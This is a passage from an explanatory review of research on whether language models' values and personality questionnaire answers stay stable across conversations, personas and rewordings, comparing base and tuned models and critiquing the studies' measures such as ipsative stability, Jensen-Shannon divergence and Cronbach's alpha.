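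The conversations differed too, because each model wrote its own. In the researchers' example of the base format, Gandalf's explanation of a grammar mistake breaks off in the middle, the simulated user replies that it doesn't understand, and Gandalf starts again. In their two examples of the tuned formats, the model corrects the sentence and the user thanks it. If this is typical, base models faced the questionnaire after odder and more varied text. Their values could have looked less stable for that reason alone. A stricter test would give both members of a pair the same conversation, written in advance. (In ordinary use, though, a model's own replies are always part of its context, so the researchers' design is closer to what a user would see.)

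The study also lacks a baseline for ordinary variation between conversations. The researchers correlated the profile after a chat about chess with the profile after a chat about grammar, but did not correlate the profiles after two different chats about chess. Perhaps a base model's profile would have differed just as much between any two conversations, in which case the topic has little effect.

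Part of the measured gap may also reflect how decisively the models answer, because the study takes the most probable letter as each model's answer. Suppose a base model gives 18% probability to "like me" and 17% to "not like me", while its tuned version gives them 60% and 10%. A slight change in context could reverse the order for the base model but not for the tuned one. The researchers would then record a jump of several points on the scale for the base model and no change for the tuned one, even if the context shifted both models' probabilities equally. An average rating weighted by the six probabilities would be less sensitive to this difference in decisiveness.

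The last problem is the order of the answer options. The published method implies, but doesn't state, that each of the 50 orders stayed the same across the five topics. If so, a preference for one letter can look like a stable profile, as the previous section explained, but only if the order differs between portraits. It probably did, since the two portraits in the example prompts have different orders. A base model that always chose the same letter would then have scored close to 1, which would make the low scores of base models stronger evidence that their profiles are unstable.

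But if all 40 portraits in a run shared one order of answer options, the same bias would have the opposite effect. A model that nearly always chose A would give nearly every portrait the same rating, and the few exceptions would determine how its values ranked. Its stability could then be close to 0 even though its answers hardly changed. The explanation for the low scores of models such as Llama 2 70B therefore depends partly on whether the portraits shared one order, which the published method does not specify.

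None of these differences disproves the effect of tuning, and the gaps of 0.25 or more are too large to dismiss. But the result applies to tuned models in their own format, after conversations they generated themselves, and it can't be attributed to the training alone.

### The comparison with people

Kovač and colleagues compared the correlations with results from two long-term studies of people's values by the psychologist Michele Vecchione and colleagues. The average ipsative stability was 0.66 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.59 for young adults followed from age 20 to 28.

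The comparison heavily favours the models. The people grew up by two or eight years between questionnaires, while the models only had a chat about a different topic. People's values may also be less settled at these ages than later in life. A model that scores below the human figures has therefore done worse on an easier test, and the researchers conclude that it is less stable than people. They draw no conclusion about models that score above the human figures. People who filled in the questionnaire twice in one afternoon, after two short chats, might well score higher than Mixtral-Instruct's 0.84.

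By this standard, 17 of the 21 models were less stable than people. The four exceptions were the two versions of Mixtral-Instruct, Zephyr and Qwen-72B, and even Zephyr's 0.62 is below the figure for the children. For base models, "less stable than people" describes their answers to the questionnaire. It doesn't show that their values change more easily, because it is unclear whether a base model answers as any one respondent.

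### Stability with personas

The researchers had the models play two populations: 60 characters from Tolkien's books, including villains such as Sauron and Shelob, and 50 real people, from Marilyn Monroe to Joseph Stalin. Each persona answered the questionnaire after each of the five topics. The researchers then calculated rank-order stability for each value and averaged the results. They did this five times, collecting 50,000 answers per model for the real people and 60,000 for the Tolkien characters.

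Mixtral-Instruct was again the most stable, but its scores were much lower than before, at 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. On the Tolkien characters, its 4-bit version scored 0.30, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 0.28, Qwen-72B 0.24 and the two GPT-3.5 models 0.20 and 0.15. On the real people, Qwen-72B scored 0.46, close to Mixtral-Instruct's score. Every model scored below both human figures for rank-order stability, which are 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28.

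Tuning had no consistent effect on this measure. The Llama 2 chat models, for instance, were about as unstable as their base versions. This limits general claims about tuning, because people usually ask tuned models to play characters. A tuned model may keep its own values in the same order across topics and still fail to keep Gandalf more benevolent than Saruman when playing them.

The letter bias is less of a problem here if all the personas see the options in the same order. A preference for one letter pushes every persona towards the same answer, so it can't create a stable order among them, though it can hide one by making their scores too similar to rank reliably.

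The five topics probably also made the models look more stable than they are. Kovač and colleagues also tested Mixtral-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 on 14 topics, with both models playing the Tolkien characters. Average rank-order stability was 0.33 for Mixtral-Instruct, down from 0.43 in the main experiment, and 0.22 for Mistral-Instruct-v0.2, down from 0.28. Topics with longer opening messages tended to produce lower stability.

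### How the characters became alike

As conversations grew longer, Mixtral-Instruct's Tolkien characters drifted towards one neutral profile and rank-order stability fell, as the previous section described. Nearly all of the fall, from 0.42 to about 0.16, came within the first 35 messages. The test covers one run of one model, because each conversation length needs so many answers.

At 43 messages the characters' ipsative stability went up slightly. They were becoming more consistent by losing what made them different from one another, so the increase was not an improvement.

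Kovač and colleagues also compared the characters' order on each value after a conversation with their order when the questionnaire came straight after the persona instruction. As conversations grew longer, the order became less similar to this reference, and the orders after different topics became less similar to each other. The orders always correlated more strongly with the reference than with each other. The researchers conclude that the conversations shift the order in different directions.

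The two findings are consistent with each other. As the characters' profiles approach the neutral one, their scores get closer together, so small influences from the conversation are enough to change their order.

This test included only Mixtral-Instruct, so it can't show whether a base model drifts in the same way. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes the drift, since developers currently tune models to be assistant-like chatbots. This is plausible, but the drift could also happen if the persona instruction loses influence as more text comes after it.

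In the conference version of the study, Kovač and colleagues varied conversation length from one to nine messages for 13 models without a persona, some base and some tuned, and each model's ipsative stability stayed about the same. The persona test used longer conversations, of 43 messages. A model without a persona also has less room to drift, because it presumably starts near its neutral profile.

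### Donations, a lost bag and religion

In the questionnaire, the model only rates portraits, so Kovač and colleagues added three tasks in which the persona has to make a choice. They call these tasks behavioural, although the model still only picks a lettered answer about an invented situation.

- **Donation**: a Tolkien character meets a hungry beggar and decides how many silver coins to give. There are 100 beggars with different names, 20 from each of five fictional races.
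- **Stealing**: a character finds a bag of gold with the owner's name on it. The options range from keeping all the gold to travelling for up to a month to return it.
- **Religion**: a real person plans a schedule and decides how much time to spend on things like prayer, meditation and reading holy texts. This task has only six questions.

The researchers calculated rank-order stability as before, but replaced value scores with measures such as the amount given to each race. The highest stabilities were 0.16 for stealing, 0.31 for donations and 0.68 for religion. Religion was probably the easiest because the population includes two popes, Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama, who are easy to rank.

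The model families that scored highest on the questionnaire also scored highest on the other tasks, most clearly on religion. Qwen-72B had the highest score on that task, just ahead of Mixtral-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct-v0.2. This suggests that the differences between models aren't specific to one questionnaire, though all the tasks share the same conversations and multiple-choice format.

The donation task offers little support for an effect of tuning, because base Mixtral did about as well as Mixtral-Instruct in both versions of the paper by Kovač and colleagues. The conference version reports 0.31 for Mixtral-Instruct and 0.28 for base Mixtral, and 0.17 and 0.18 for their 4-bit copies. The journal version assigns the 0.28 to the 4-bit copy of Mixtral-Instruct instead, but it also describes base Mixtral as matching the best models on this task.

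The researchers then tested whether a character's values predicted its donations. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on Universalism and Benevolence gave more, and those who scored higher on Power and Achievement gave less. But the correlations were weak. Even for Mixtral-Instruct, the one between Benevolence and donations was below 0.3. The profile is therefore somewhat related to the model's choices elsewhere, but it would predict any particular decision poorly.

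### The researchers' explanations

Kovač and colleagues expected tuning to increase stability because it adapts a model to following instructions, the dialogue format and answering questions. They also note that tuning often includes "aligning" a model to make unwanted behaviour less likely, which can make it worse at simulating villains. They hypothesize that these opposing effects explain why tuning consistently improved ipsative stability without personas but not rank-order stability with them.

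They did not test this directly, for example by calculating stability separately for heroes and villains, and one of their results is mild evidence against it. When they plotted the Tolkien characters by the values Mixtral-Instruct expressed for them, the good characters fell on one side and the evil ones on the other. So at least this tuned model could still give villains different values from heroes after a short conversation. But it also has the highest rank-order stability, so less stable tuned models may have had more trouble with villains.

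The researchers also compared the methods of tuning.

| Method | Models | Their finding |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 and v0.2 | Very effective with adequate training data |
| DPO | Mixtral-Instruct, Zephyr | Beneficial, with an effect for Mixtral on everything except the stealing task |
| RLHF | Llama 2 chat models | No clear benefit, except for ipsative stability and the religion task |

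Each tuning method appears mostly in one model family, so differences between methods could equally come from the base models or training data. Mixtral-Instruct had supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and the study doesn't include a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so its gain may not come from DPO at all. The reported DPO effect for Mixtral on the donation task is also hard to reconcile with base Mixtral's high score on that task.

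The Mistral family allows a better comparison because its models share the same base. The researchers describe Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 as the most stable of the family, followed by Zephyr and then the other two. That ranking is wrong for ipsative stability, where Zephyr scored 0.62 and Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 scored 0.48. For this family, the best tuning method depends on whether the model is playing a persona.

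The researchers also found a large gap between Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 and v0.2. Both had only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to the quality or amount of the training data. If they are right, models tuned by the same method can differ a good deal, so it is risky to credit any of these results to a method. The weak verdict on RLHF is open to doubt for a similar reason. Llama 2 70B Chat went through RLHF, and its ipsative stability rose from 0.17 to 0.47, the only such gain for which the text gives both figures.

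The researchers also suspect that the amount of training text affects stability more than model size does. The Qwen models became more stable as they grew, but the larger ones had also trained on more text (2.2, 2.4 and 3 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text). The three sizes of Llama 2 all trained on 2 trillion tokens, and most of the models were unstable at every size. The inference is weak because size and training text increase together in the Qwen models, and nearly every Llama 2 score is low.

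The newer of the two GPT-3.5 models was slightly but consistently less stable than the older one. The researchers suggest that further alignment tuning made the newer model less able to play evil or controversial people and more likely to adapt to whoever it is talking to. This is a guess, because OpenAI had released no details of either model's training. Still, tuning might lower stability as well as raise it, depending on the developer's goal.

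### Newer models on the leaderboard

All 21 models date from 2023 or January 2024. The research group behind the study has since tested newer ones for the Flowers Team's public *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which covers 31 models, the latest from 2025. The leaderboard measures rank-order stability with personas.

| Model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 0.813 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.810 |
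| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.554 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.310 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 0.281 |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.018 |
| Random answers | −0.009 |

The test is harder than the one in the paper. The Flowers Team used a new population of 50 personas and started many of the conversations with Reddit posts, so some contexts are about 6,000 tokens long. Each persona now discusses its own topic instead of sharing one with the others, and the researchers compare the whole population under one set of 50 topics with the same population under another. In the chess and grammar conversations, every persona still gets the same opening, but the simulated user now also plays a random persona.

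The two models that appear in both tests scored much lower on the new one. Mixtral-Instruct fell from 0.43 or 0.50, depending on the population, to 0.28. Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 fell from 0.28 on the Tolkien characters to 0.03, barely above the Flowers Team's baseline of random answers.

Even so, 16 of the 31 models scored above 0.57, the human figure for ages 10 to 12, and 14 scored above 0.66, the figure for ages 20 to 28, so the finding that every model playing personas is less stable than people no longer holds. By the researchers' own reasoning, the new scores also don't show that these models are as stable as people, because the human figures still span years.

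Stability seems more clearly tied to size among the newer models than it was in the paper. In the Llama 3 series, it rises steadily from 0.02 at 1 billion parameters to 0.81 at 70 billion, and the three Qwen2.5-VL models show the same pattern. Some models are exceptions. Qwen3-4B scored 0.66, about the same as the far larger Qwen3-235B at 0.68, and Microsoft's phi-4 scored only 0.10.

The Flowers Team used a single order of the answer options for the leaderboard because results in the paper had varied little between orders. That is reassuring about the averages with personas, but letter bias could still affect ipsative stability, since the results could be similar across orders and all contain the same bias.

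The leaderboard can't be used to update the comparison between base and tuned models, because none of its entries is labelled as a base model. It also leaves out ipsative stability, the only measure on which tuning had a consistent effect in the 2024 study.

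## The 2024 survey-question study that found base models more consistent

Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang published *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* in November 2024. They found the opposite of the questionnaire study, with base models generally more consistent than the tuned models made from them. But they measured something different, asking models for opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and gun control instead of ratings of portraits, and changing the question itself instead of the conversation before it.

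Moore and colleagues deliberately did not use a fixed list of values. They treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value, so they checked directly whether a model's stance is consistent, whatever that stance is.

### Four ways of asking again

| Kind of consistency | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of one question | "Do you think that" becomes "In your view" |
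| Topic | The question, within one subject | Whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, then whether it should be legal |
| Use-case | The form of the answer | A choice between "yes" and "no", then a paragraph of arguments |
| Multilingual | The language | The same question in English, Chinese, German and Japanese |

"Topic" here means the subject of the questions, whereas in the study by Kovač and colleagues it meant the subject of the conversation before the questions.

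The researchers used GPT-4 to write nearly all of the dataset, including topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, yes-or-no questions on each topic, the stance each answer expresses, the paraphrases and the translations. The total of 8,005 questions on 335 topics counts every wording and translation. Without the translations, there are 180 topics and about 760 distinct questions, each in roughly five wordings.

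Two of the researchers read the questions in English and deleted those that were too vague. They also read the English paraphrases and found that only three of the 657 on controversial topics changed the meaning. But in German, Chinese and Japanese, fluent annotators judged that only 69% of the sets of paraphrases had the same meaning throughout. Some of the inconsistency in those languages may therefore come from the questions.

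### Models, prompts and participants

| Tuned model | Its base model | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | 70 billion and 7 billion | All four |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 | 70 billion and 8 billion | All four |
| Yi Chat | Yi | 34 billion | English, Chinese |
| Japanese StableLM | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Japanese |
| Command R | Not tested | 35 billion | All four |
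| GPT-4o | Not available | Not public | All four |

The two small pairs were not in the first version of the paper, and the main conclusions concern the large models.

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each answer letter. They used each prompt once and shuffled the order of the answers. They also checked that the models put most of their probability on the answer letters, so the results don't depend on small differences between unlikely outputs.

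Base models needed help to answer in this form, so their prompts began with a solved example, "Is this a question?", with "yes" as the chosen answer. Because the researchers added such an example only where a model needed one, base and tuned models again saw slightly different prompts.

Smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, showed an order bias, while the larger ones and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did not. Because the researchers shuffled the answers, this bias would make a model seem less consistent than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly found a preference for the letter A that was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

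The human comparison group was 165 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They answered only the controversial American questions, in English. Eighty-four participants each answered several questions on one topic, and the other 81 each answered all the paraphrases of one question per topic.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare two answers, Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities behind them. Suppose a model gives "supports" 80% and "opposes" 20% on one question, and 60% and 40% on the next. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart these two distributions are. It relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

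H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

With two answers, the entropy is 1 bit for a 50/50 split and 0 for complete certainty. If M is the average of the distributions P and Q, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

It is 0 if the distributions are the same. It reaches 1 bit if the model is certain of one answer the first time and of the opposite answer the second.

Each topic has four or five questions, so the researchers need a version of the divergence that can compare more than two distributions. They first find the centroid, the single distribution with the lowest average divergence from all the others. The inconsistency score, which they call the d-dimensional divergence, is the average divergence between each distribution and that centroid. A lower score means a more consistent model.

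The published scores are probably distances, which are the square roots of the divergences in the paper's formula. The paper gives the maximum score for two possible answers as about 0.46, which doesn't match the formula. For two certain and opposite answers, the centroid is 50/50, and each answer diverges from it by 0.31 bits, or 0.22 in the natural units that many programs use. The square root of 0.22 is 0.46, and the same calculation reproduces the paper's maximum of 0.56 for three answers. A standard routine in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns this square root.

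### Two reversals with very different scores

Two models could both switch from supporting euthanasia to opposing it when the question changes, one with low confidence and the other with high confidence.

| Supports / opposes, before and after | Divergence between the two answers | Score on the paper's apparent scale |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45, then 45/55 | 0.007 bits | 0.035 |
| 95/5, then 5/95 | 0.71 bits | 0.38 |

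In both rows the average distribution is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The hesitant model's answers have an entropy of 0.993 bits each, and subtracting that from 1 gives a divergence of 0.007. The confident model's answers have an entropy of 0.286 bits each, which gives a divergence of 0.714. Both models reversed their preferred answer, but the confident model's divergence is about a hundred times larger. Taking the square root reduces the ratio to about ten.

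A model that keeps the same top answer can even score worse than one that reverses it. If a model shifts from 95/5 to 60/40, "supports" stays on top, but the divergence is 0.14 bits, about 19 times that of the hesitant reversal. A model that answered 50/50 to everything would get a perfect score without expressing any view.

The researchers chose the measure partly for this property. In an appendix, they object that a simpler measure based only on top answers treats opposite answers the same whether the model is certain or uncertain. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to see how much a model's probabilities move, since a shift from 55% to 45% is small. But this property makes the score a poor guide to whether a model keeps the same view, especially when one group of models is more hesitant than the other.

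### The results for base and tuned models

The base models had higher topic consistency than their tuned versions. The text gives detailed figures for the base and tuned versions of one large model, Llama 3 70B, and for people.

| Topic inconsistency | Mean | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

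The paper's main comparison is between the models' mean scores, and the tuned model's is about 60% higher than the base model's. Their ranges across topics differ even more. On euthanasia, the tuned model scored about 0.4, close to the maximum, and the base model about 0.2. On women's rights, the tuned model scored 0 and the base model about 0.1, so the tuned model was more consistent on that topic. Moore and colleagues describe base models as "more consistently consistent", and note that tuned models, like people, vary a lot from topic to topic.

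Base models were also more consistent than their tuned versions across paraphrases of a question, except in the Llama 3 pair. The tuned Llama 3 was most likely about a third less inconsistent than its base. One sentence in the paper describes the tuned version as about 33% "less paraphrase consistent", but a figure caption names Llama 3 as the one pair in which the base model was not more consistent. The paper's first version mixed up "consistent" and "inconsistent" throughout this passage, and the revision seems to have missed one instance.

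Llama 3 is the clearest example of a base model being more consistent than its tuned version, but the tuned version was more consistent when the same question was reworded. The tuned model kept its answer across rewordings, but gave different answers to different questions about euthanasia.

This second behaviour may not be a fault. The five euthanasia questions ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, whether people should be able to decide when they die, whether legalisation could be a slippery slope and whether people could misuse it. Someone can answer "yes" to all five without contradiction, but the scoring counts the first three answers as support and the last two as opposition. For reasons like this, the researchers expected less consistency within topics than between paraphrases. In the first version they also acknowledged that the questions in some topics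 may be less similar than those in others, which could raise the scores of both people and models.

People had the highest mean inconsistency of the three, but the comparison is unfair to them. They could only choose one answer or the other, so any change counted as a switch from complete certainty in one to complete certainty in the other, while a model could change by a few percentage points. The researchers say they probably overestimated human inconsistency.

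### Could hesitancy explain the result?

The base Llama 3's mean of 0.12 is compatible with a good deal of switching between support and opposition. A model that splits its probability 67/33 on every question in a topic, favouring support on half of the questions and opposition on the other half, would score about 0.12 on the paper's apparent scale. A model that is certain of every answer and takes the same side on four questions out of five would score about 0.27, which is much worse, even though it keeps to one side far more often.

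Hesitancy would also explain why base models' scores varied so little across topics. If a model's answer probabilities always stay between 35% and 65%, no topic can score above about 0.11, however often the preferred answer changes. A confident model can score anywhere from 0, if it always prefers the same answer, to the maximum.

This argument is about the measure and doesn't show that the base models were hesitant. The entropy of their individual answers would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it. An appendix rescores the American questions with the measure based on top answers, and the gap between people and models shrinks, as one would expect if part of the models' apparent consistency came from reversals at low confidence. But the researchers discuss only the comparison with people, not the one between base and tuned models.

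Other studies suggest that base models do spread their answers more. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which Moore wrote with Taylor Sorensen and others, compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 on questions from international opinion surveys and a personality test. The entropy of the models' answers fell after tuning. The paper's explanation is that training to predict text rewards a model for giving each answer about as often as people write it, while tuning does not. A base model's 60/40 split between two answers may therefore reflect disagreement among the people who wrote its training text rather than a single respondent's doubt.

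Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the entropy of base models' answers to census questions rose with model size, even before averaging over answer orders. This suggests that the large base models Moore and colleagues relied on would have the highest-entropy answers. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not use the questions that GPT-4 wrote for Moore and colleagues, so the evidence is indirect.

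A measure that counts hesitancy as inconsistency can instead make the tuned model look more consistent. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sampled several free-text answers to the same yes-or-no questions and sorted each answer into "yes", "no" or "both". Llama 2 Chat took the same stance across samples much more often than base Llama 2. If a model leans 55/45, repeated sampling will produce both answers, even though its underlying probabilities are the same each time and the divergence between them is zero.

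Part of the chat model's steadiness came from answering "both", which is consistent but doesn't favour either side. Putting example answers in the base model's prompt also made its stance steadier. Moore and colleagues gave only some models a solved example, which might have had a similar effect, although it was a single example unrelated to values.

The hesitancy explanation would be easy to test directly, because the researchers have published their code and questions. Someone could count how often each model's preferred answer changes and report the entropy of its answers alongside that count. If base models still changed their preferred answer less often, the explanation would be mostly wrong.

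### Controversial and uncontroversial topics

The models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks and Thanksgiving in the United States or Mount Fuji and sushi in Japan. The tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on these as on controversial topics. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at about 17%.

The study used GPT-4 to classify topics as controversial or uncontroversial, and human annotators only partly agreed with the labels. They rated the questions as controversial for 77% of the topics on the controversial lists, but also for 46% of those on the uncontroversial lists. Among American topics, they did so for 11 of the 20 on the uncontroversial list. Women's rights and euthanasia were both labeled controversial, so the contrast between them is within a single category.

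The wording of the questions complicates the comparison between controversial and uncontroversial topics. Moore and colleagues found that models lean towards "yes" whatever the question. In the American set, "yes" expresses support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore look far more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as gun control. It would look perfectly consistent on women's rights, where "yes" means support in all four questions, and inconsistent on euthanasia, where "yes" means support in some questions and opposition in others.

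The researchers repeated their analysis using only questions where "yes" means support, and overall consistency changed little. They report this check for the models' overall scores rather than by topic, so a tendency to say "yes" could still explain some of the gap between the two kinds of topic. It can't explain all of it, because sex education was among the four most consistent topics even though a supporter would presumably answer "no" to two of its four questions. Those two ask about abstinence-only teaching and whether lessons increase teenage sexual activity.

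### Free text and translation

In the use-case comparison, each model wrote a paragraph of arguments about a question, and the tuned Llama 3 judged which answer the paragraph favoured. Its labels agreed well with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The tuned models were generally somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. Yi and Japanese StableLM were 27% and 57% more topic-consistent in multiple choice, while Llama 2 was 20% more topic-consistent in free text.

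All the models, including Yi from a Chinese developer, were most consistent in English on American topics. Most were slightly more consistent when given the option to abstain.

The paper compares base and tuned models only across paraphrases and topics, not translations, and it reports free-text results for tuned models alone. Its finding that base models are more consistent therefore applies to multiple-choice answers within one language.

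### The researchers' view of the cause

Moore and colleagues suspect that the tuning data made tuned models vary more between topics, but the models' developers had not published it. They also speculate that safety training may not carry over from one situation to another. For instance, a model might learn a firm answer to some questions on a sensitive subject but not to others. They suggest repeating the comparison with models whose training data is fully open, so that researchers could change one part of the data at a time.

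### Stances rather than priorities

The study never correlates one ordering of values with another. It can show that a model supports both gun control and religious freedom however it is asked, but not which of the two it ranks higher, and a value profile consists of such rankings. The study also didn't question models after an earlier conversation. A model could therefore do well on all four measures and still rank its values differently after a conversation about chess.

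Schwartz's values appear only in a side experiment on whether a prompt can steer a model. The researchers used a 21-item version of the portrait questionnaire with two possible answers, "like me" and "not like me". They told the model to answer according to a named value, such as self-direction, and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer it then gave. Naming an unrelated value usually had more influence than naming the one the portrait described, and the researchers concluded that the models could not be steered toward these values.

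That conclusion may be too strong. If a model already answers "like me" to a portrait of a creative person with 95% probability, naming self-direction in the prompt can raise that probability by at most five percentage points. Naming a conflicting value could switch the answer to "not like me", which is a much larger change. The model would have responded sensibly to both instructions, but the test would rank the conflicting value as more influential. Rozen and colleagues used longer descriptions of each value and looked at the whole profile, and the models they tested did shift towards the value in the prompt.

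## Personality questionnaires before and after tuning

A personality trait describes how someone typically thinks, feels and behaves, while a value describes what they consider important. The two don't always match, since a disorganised person may care a great deal about achievement. Traits also don't compete as values do. A person can be both very sociable and very diligent, so a personality profile doesn't rank a person's priorities.

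Personality research is still relevant because researchers in that field also need to know whether a model's questionnaire answers stay consistent when the prompt changes. Two personality studies each compared six matched pairs, all with different base models, which is one more base model than in the study by Kovač and colleagues. Both used "Big Five" questionnaires that psychologists had already tested thoroughly on people. These measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience.

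### Building a population out of prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models a 300-item questionnaire with statements such as "I am the life of the party". The 2025 version of the paper covers 18 models. Psychologists judge a questionnaire by how answers vary across many respondents, but a model is only one respondent, so the researchers varied the prompt to simulate many. In each prompt, they told the model to match its answers to one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to garden. I like photography." Combining these with five ways of introducing a statement and five wordings of the answer scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

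The model saw each statement separately, and the researchers recorded whichever rating it considered most probable, much as Kovač and colleagues did.

### Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the answers to statements about the same trait rise and fall together across respondents. For k statements, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

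Suppose a questionnaire has three statements, and the answers to each have a variance of 1. If the answers are uncorrelated, their total has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the variance of the total is 6 and alpha is 0.75. If every pair correlates perfectly, the variance of the total is 9 and alpha is 1. Alpha can be negative when answers that should move together tend to move in opposite directions.

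Alpha rises with the number of statements, so a language model can get a high alpha on a long questionnaire even if its answers are only weakly correlated. The 300-item questionnaire has 60 statements per trait, so an average correlation of only 0.08 between statements gives an alpha of 0.84 (assuming equal variances). Schwartz reports a lower average reliability, 0.64, for people on the PVQ-40, but each value there has only about four portraits, so 0.64 corresponds to a higher average correlation of about 0.31.

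McDonald's omega is less sensitive to the length of the scale. It estimates how much of the variation in the total score comes from a single underlying factor, using a statistical model in which that factor influences some statements more strongly than others. Serapio-García and colleagues also used a third coefficient, Guttman's lambda-6, which measures how well the other answers predict each answer. They required at least 0.70 on all three before calling a scale acceptably reliable.

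### The six pairs

The table shows alpha for conscientiousness. The last two columns show the agreement between the 300-item questionnaire and a 44-item one, measured as the correlation between their scores for each trait, averaged over the five traits.

| Base model | Alpha, base | Alpha, tuned | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | −0.55 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
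| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Flan-PaLM is the tuned version of Google's PaLM. Tuning raised both measures in all six pairs, usually from around zero to a level psychologists would accept from people.

Size can't explain this, because small tuned models were more reliable than much larger base models. Flan-PaLM 8B had alphas between 0.75 and 0.93 for the five traits, while base PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Llama 2 7B Chat ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, far above base Llama 2 70B. Reliability increased with size among the tuned models but not among the base models.

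The results were weaker for Mistral, whose reliability rose to about 2.7 times the base model's after tuning but was still poor or worse on every trait. The model tested was Mistral-Instruct v0.1, which Kovač and colleagues found much less stable than v0.2. In both studies, then, tuning didn't guarantee consistent answers.

Base PaLM had an omega close to 1 on every trait, even though its alphas were low and sometimes negative. This may be because personality questionnaires include reverse-scored statements, where agreeing lowers the score. If a model agrees with everything under one wording of the scale and disagrees with everything under another, its answers all move together and produce one strong factor, which raises omega. But the reverse-scored answers cancel out the others in the total, which lowers alpha. The factor would then be a tendency to agree, and would have little to do with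 a trait such as conscientiousness.

In people, conscientiousness goes with valuing achievement, conformity and security, so Serapio-García and colleagues also measured these three values, using a revised version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. In the largest tuned model, Flan-PaLM 540B, these values correlated with conscientiousness at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. The correlations were generally weaker in the base models. The tuned models' answers were therefore consistent across trait and value questionnaires too, at least for these three values.

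### Why a high alpha doesn't show a stable profile

Alpha measures whether answers move together, but not how far they move. Suppose a model rates every extraversion statement 2 with one self-description and 4 with another. Its alpha is 1, although its extraversion has moved by half the length of the scale. If another model's ratings vary slightly and independently around 3, its average over 60 statements hardly changes between descriptions, but its alpha is about 0.

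If a model gives exactly the same answers every time, alpha is undefined because there is no variance to divide by. One of the tuned PaLM models did this for two of the statements, giving them the same rating in all 1,250 prompts, so the researchers had to remove those statements before they could calculate reliability.

On the 44-item questionnaire, base PaLM's scores for each trait were identical at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so at least half of the simulated respondents had exactly the same score. By this standard PaLM's answers were quite steady, though they may have had little to do with personality.

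The Llama 2 models show the difference between the two kinds of measure most clearly. The 7B and 13B chat models had good or excellent alphas for most traits, meaning that they gave related answers to related statements. Yet Kovač and colleagues found that both had low ipsative stability across conversation topics, meaning that the order of their values changed after different conversations.

The agreement between the two personality questionnaires is closer to rank-order stability, because it measures whether the simulated respondents who score high on a trait in one questionnaire also score high on it in the other. All 30 comparisons (five traits in six pairs) favoured the tuned model, whereas Kovač and colleagues found no consistent effect of tuning when models played personas. The position of the persona could explain the difference. In the personality study, the self-description came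 immediately before each statement, while in Kovač and colleagues' study a whole conversation came between the persona and the questionnaire. Tuning may help a model apply a description it has just read without helping it keep applying that description for long.

Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind instruction following and language understanding also make a model better at emulating a personality. If so, the low figures for base models may mainly show that these models didn't apply the self-descriptions. When a model doesn't apply them, there are few real differences between its simulated respondents, so its alpha would be low even if its underlying tendencies were perfectly steady.

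The five traits also overlap in the models' answers. In Flan-PaLM 62B, scores for different traits correlated at 0.46 on average across the two questionnaires, compared with 0.87 for the same trait. *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) found stronger overlap in 244 models, where four of the five traits merged into one. It also found that tuned models gave more socially desirable answers than base models. Part of the consistency that tuning produces could therefore come from a general tendency to give such answers, which would raise alpha on several traits at once.

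### How much the answers vary

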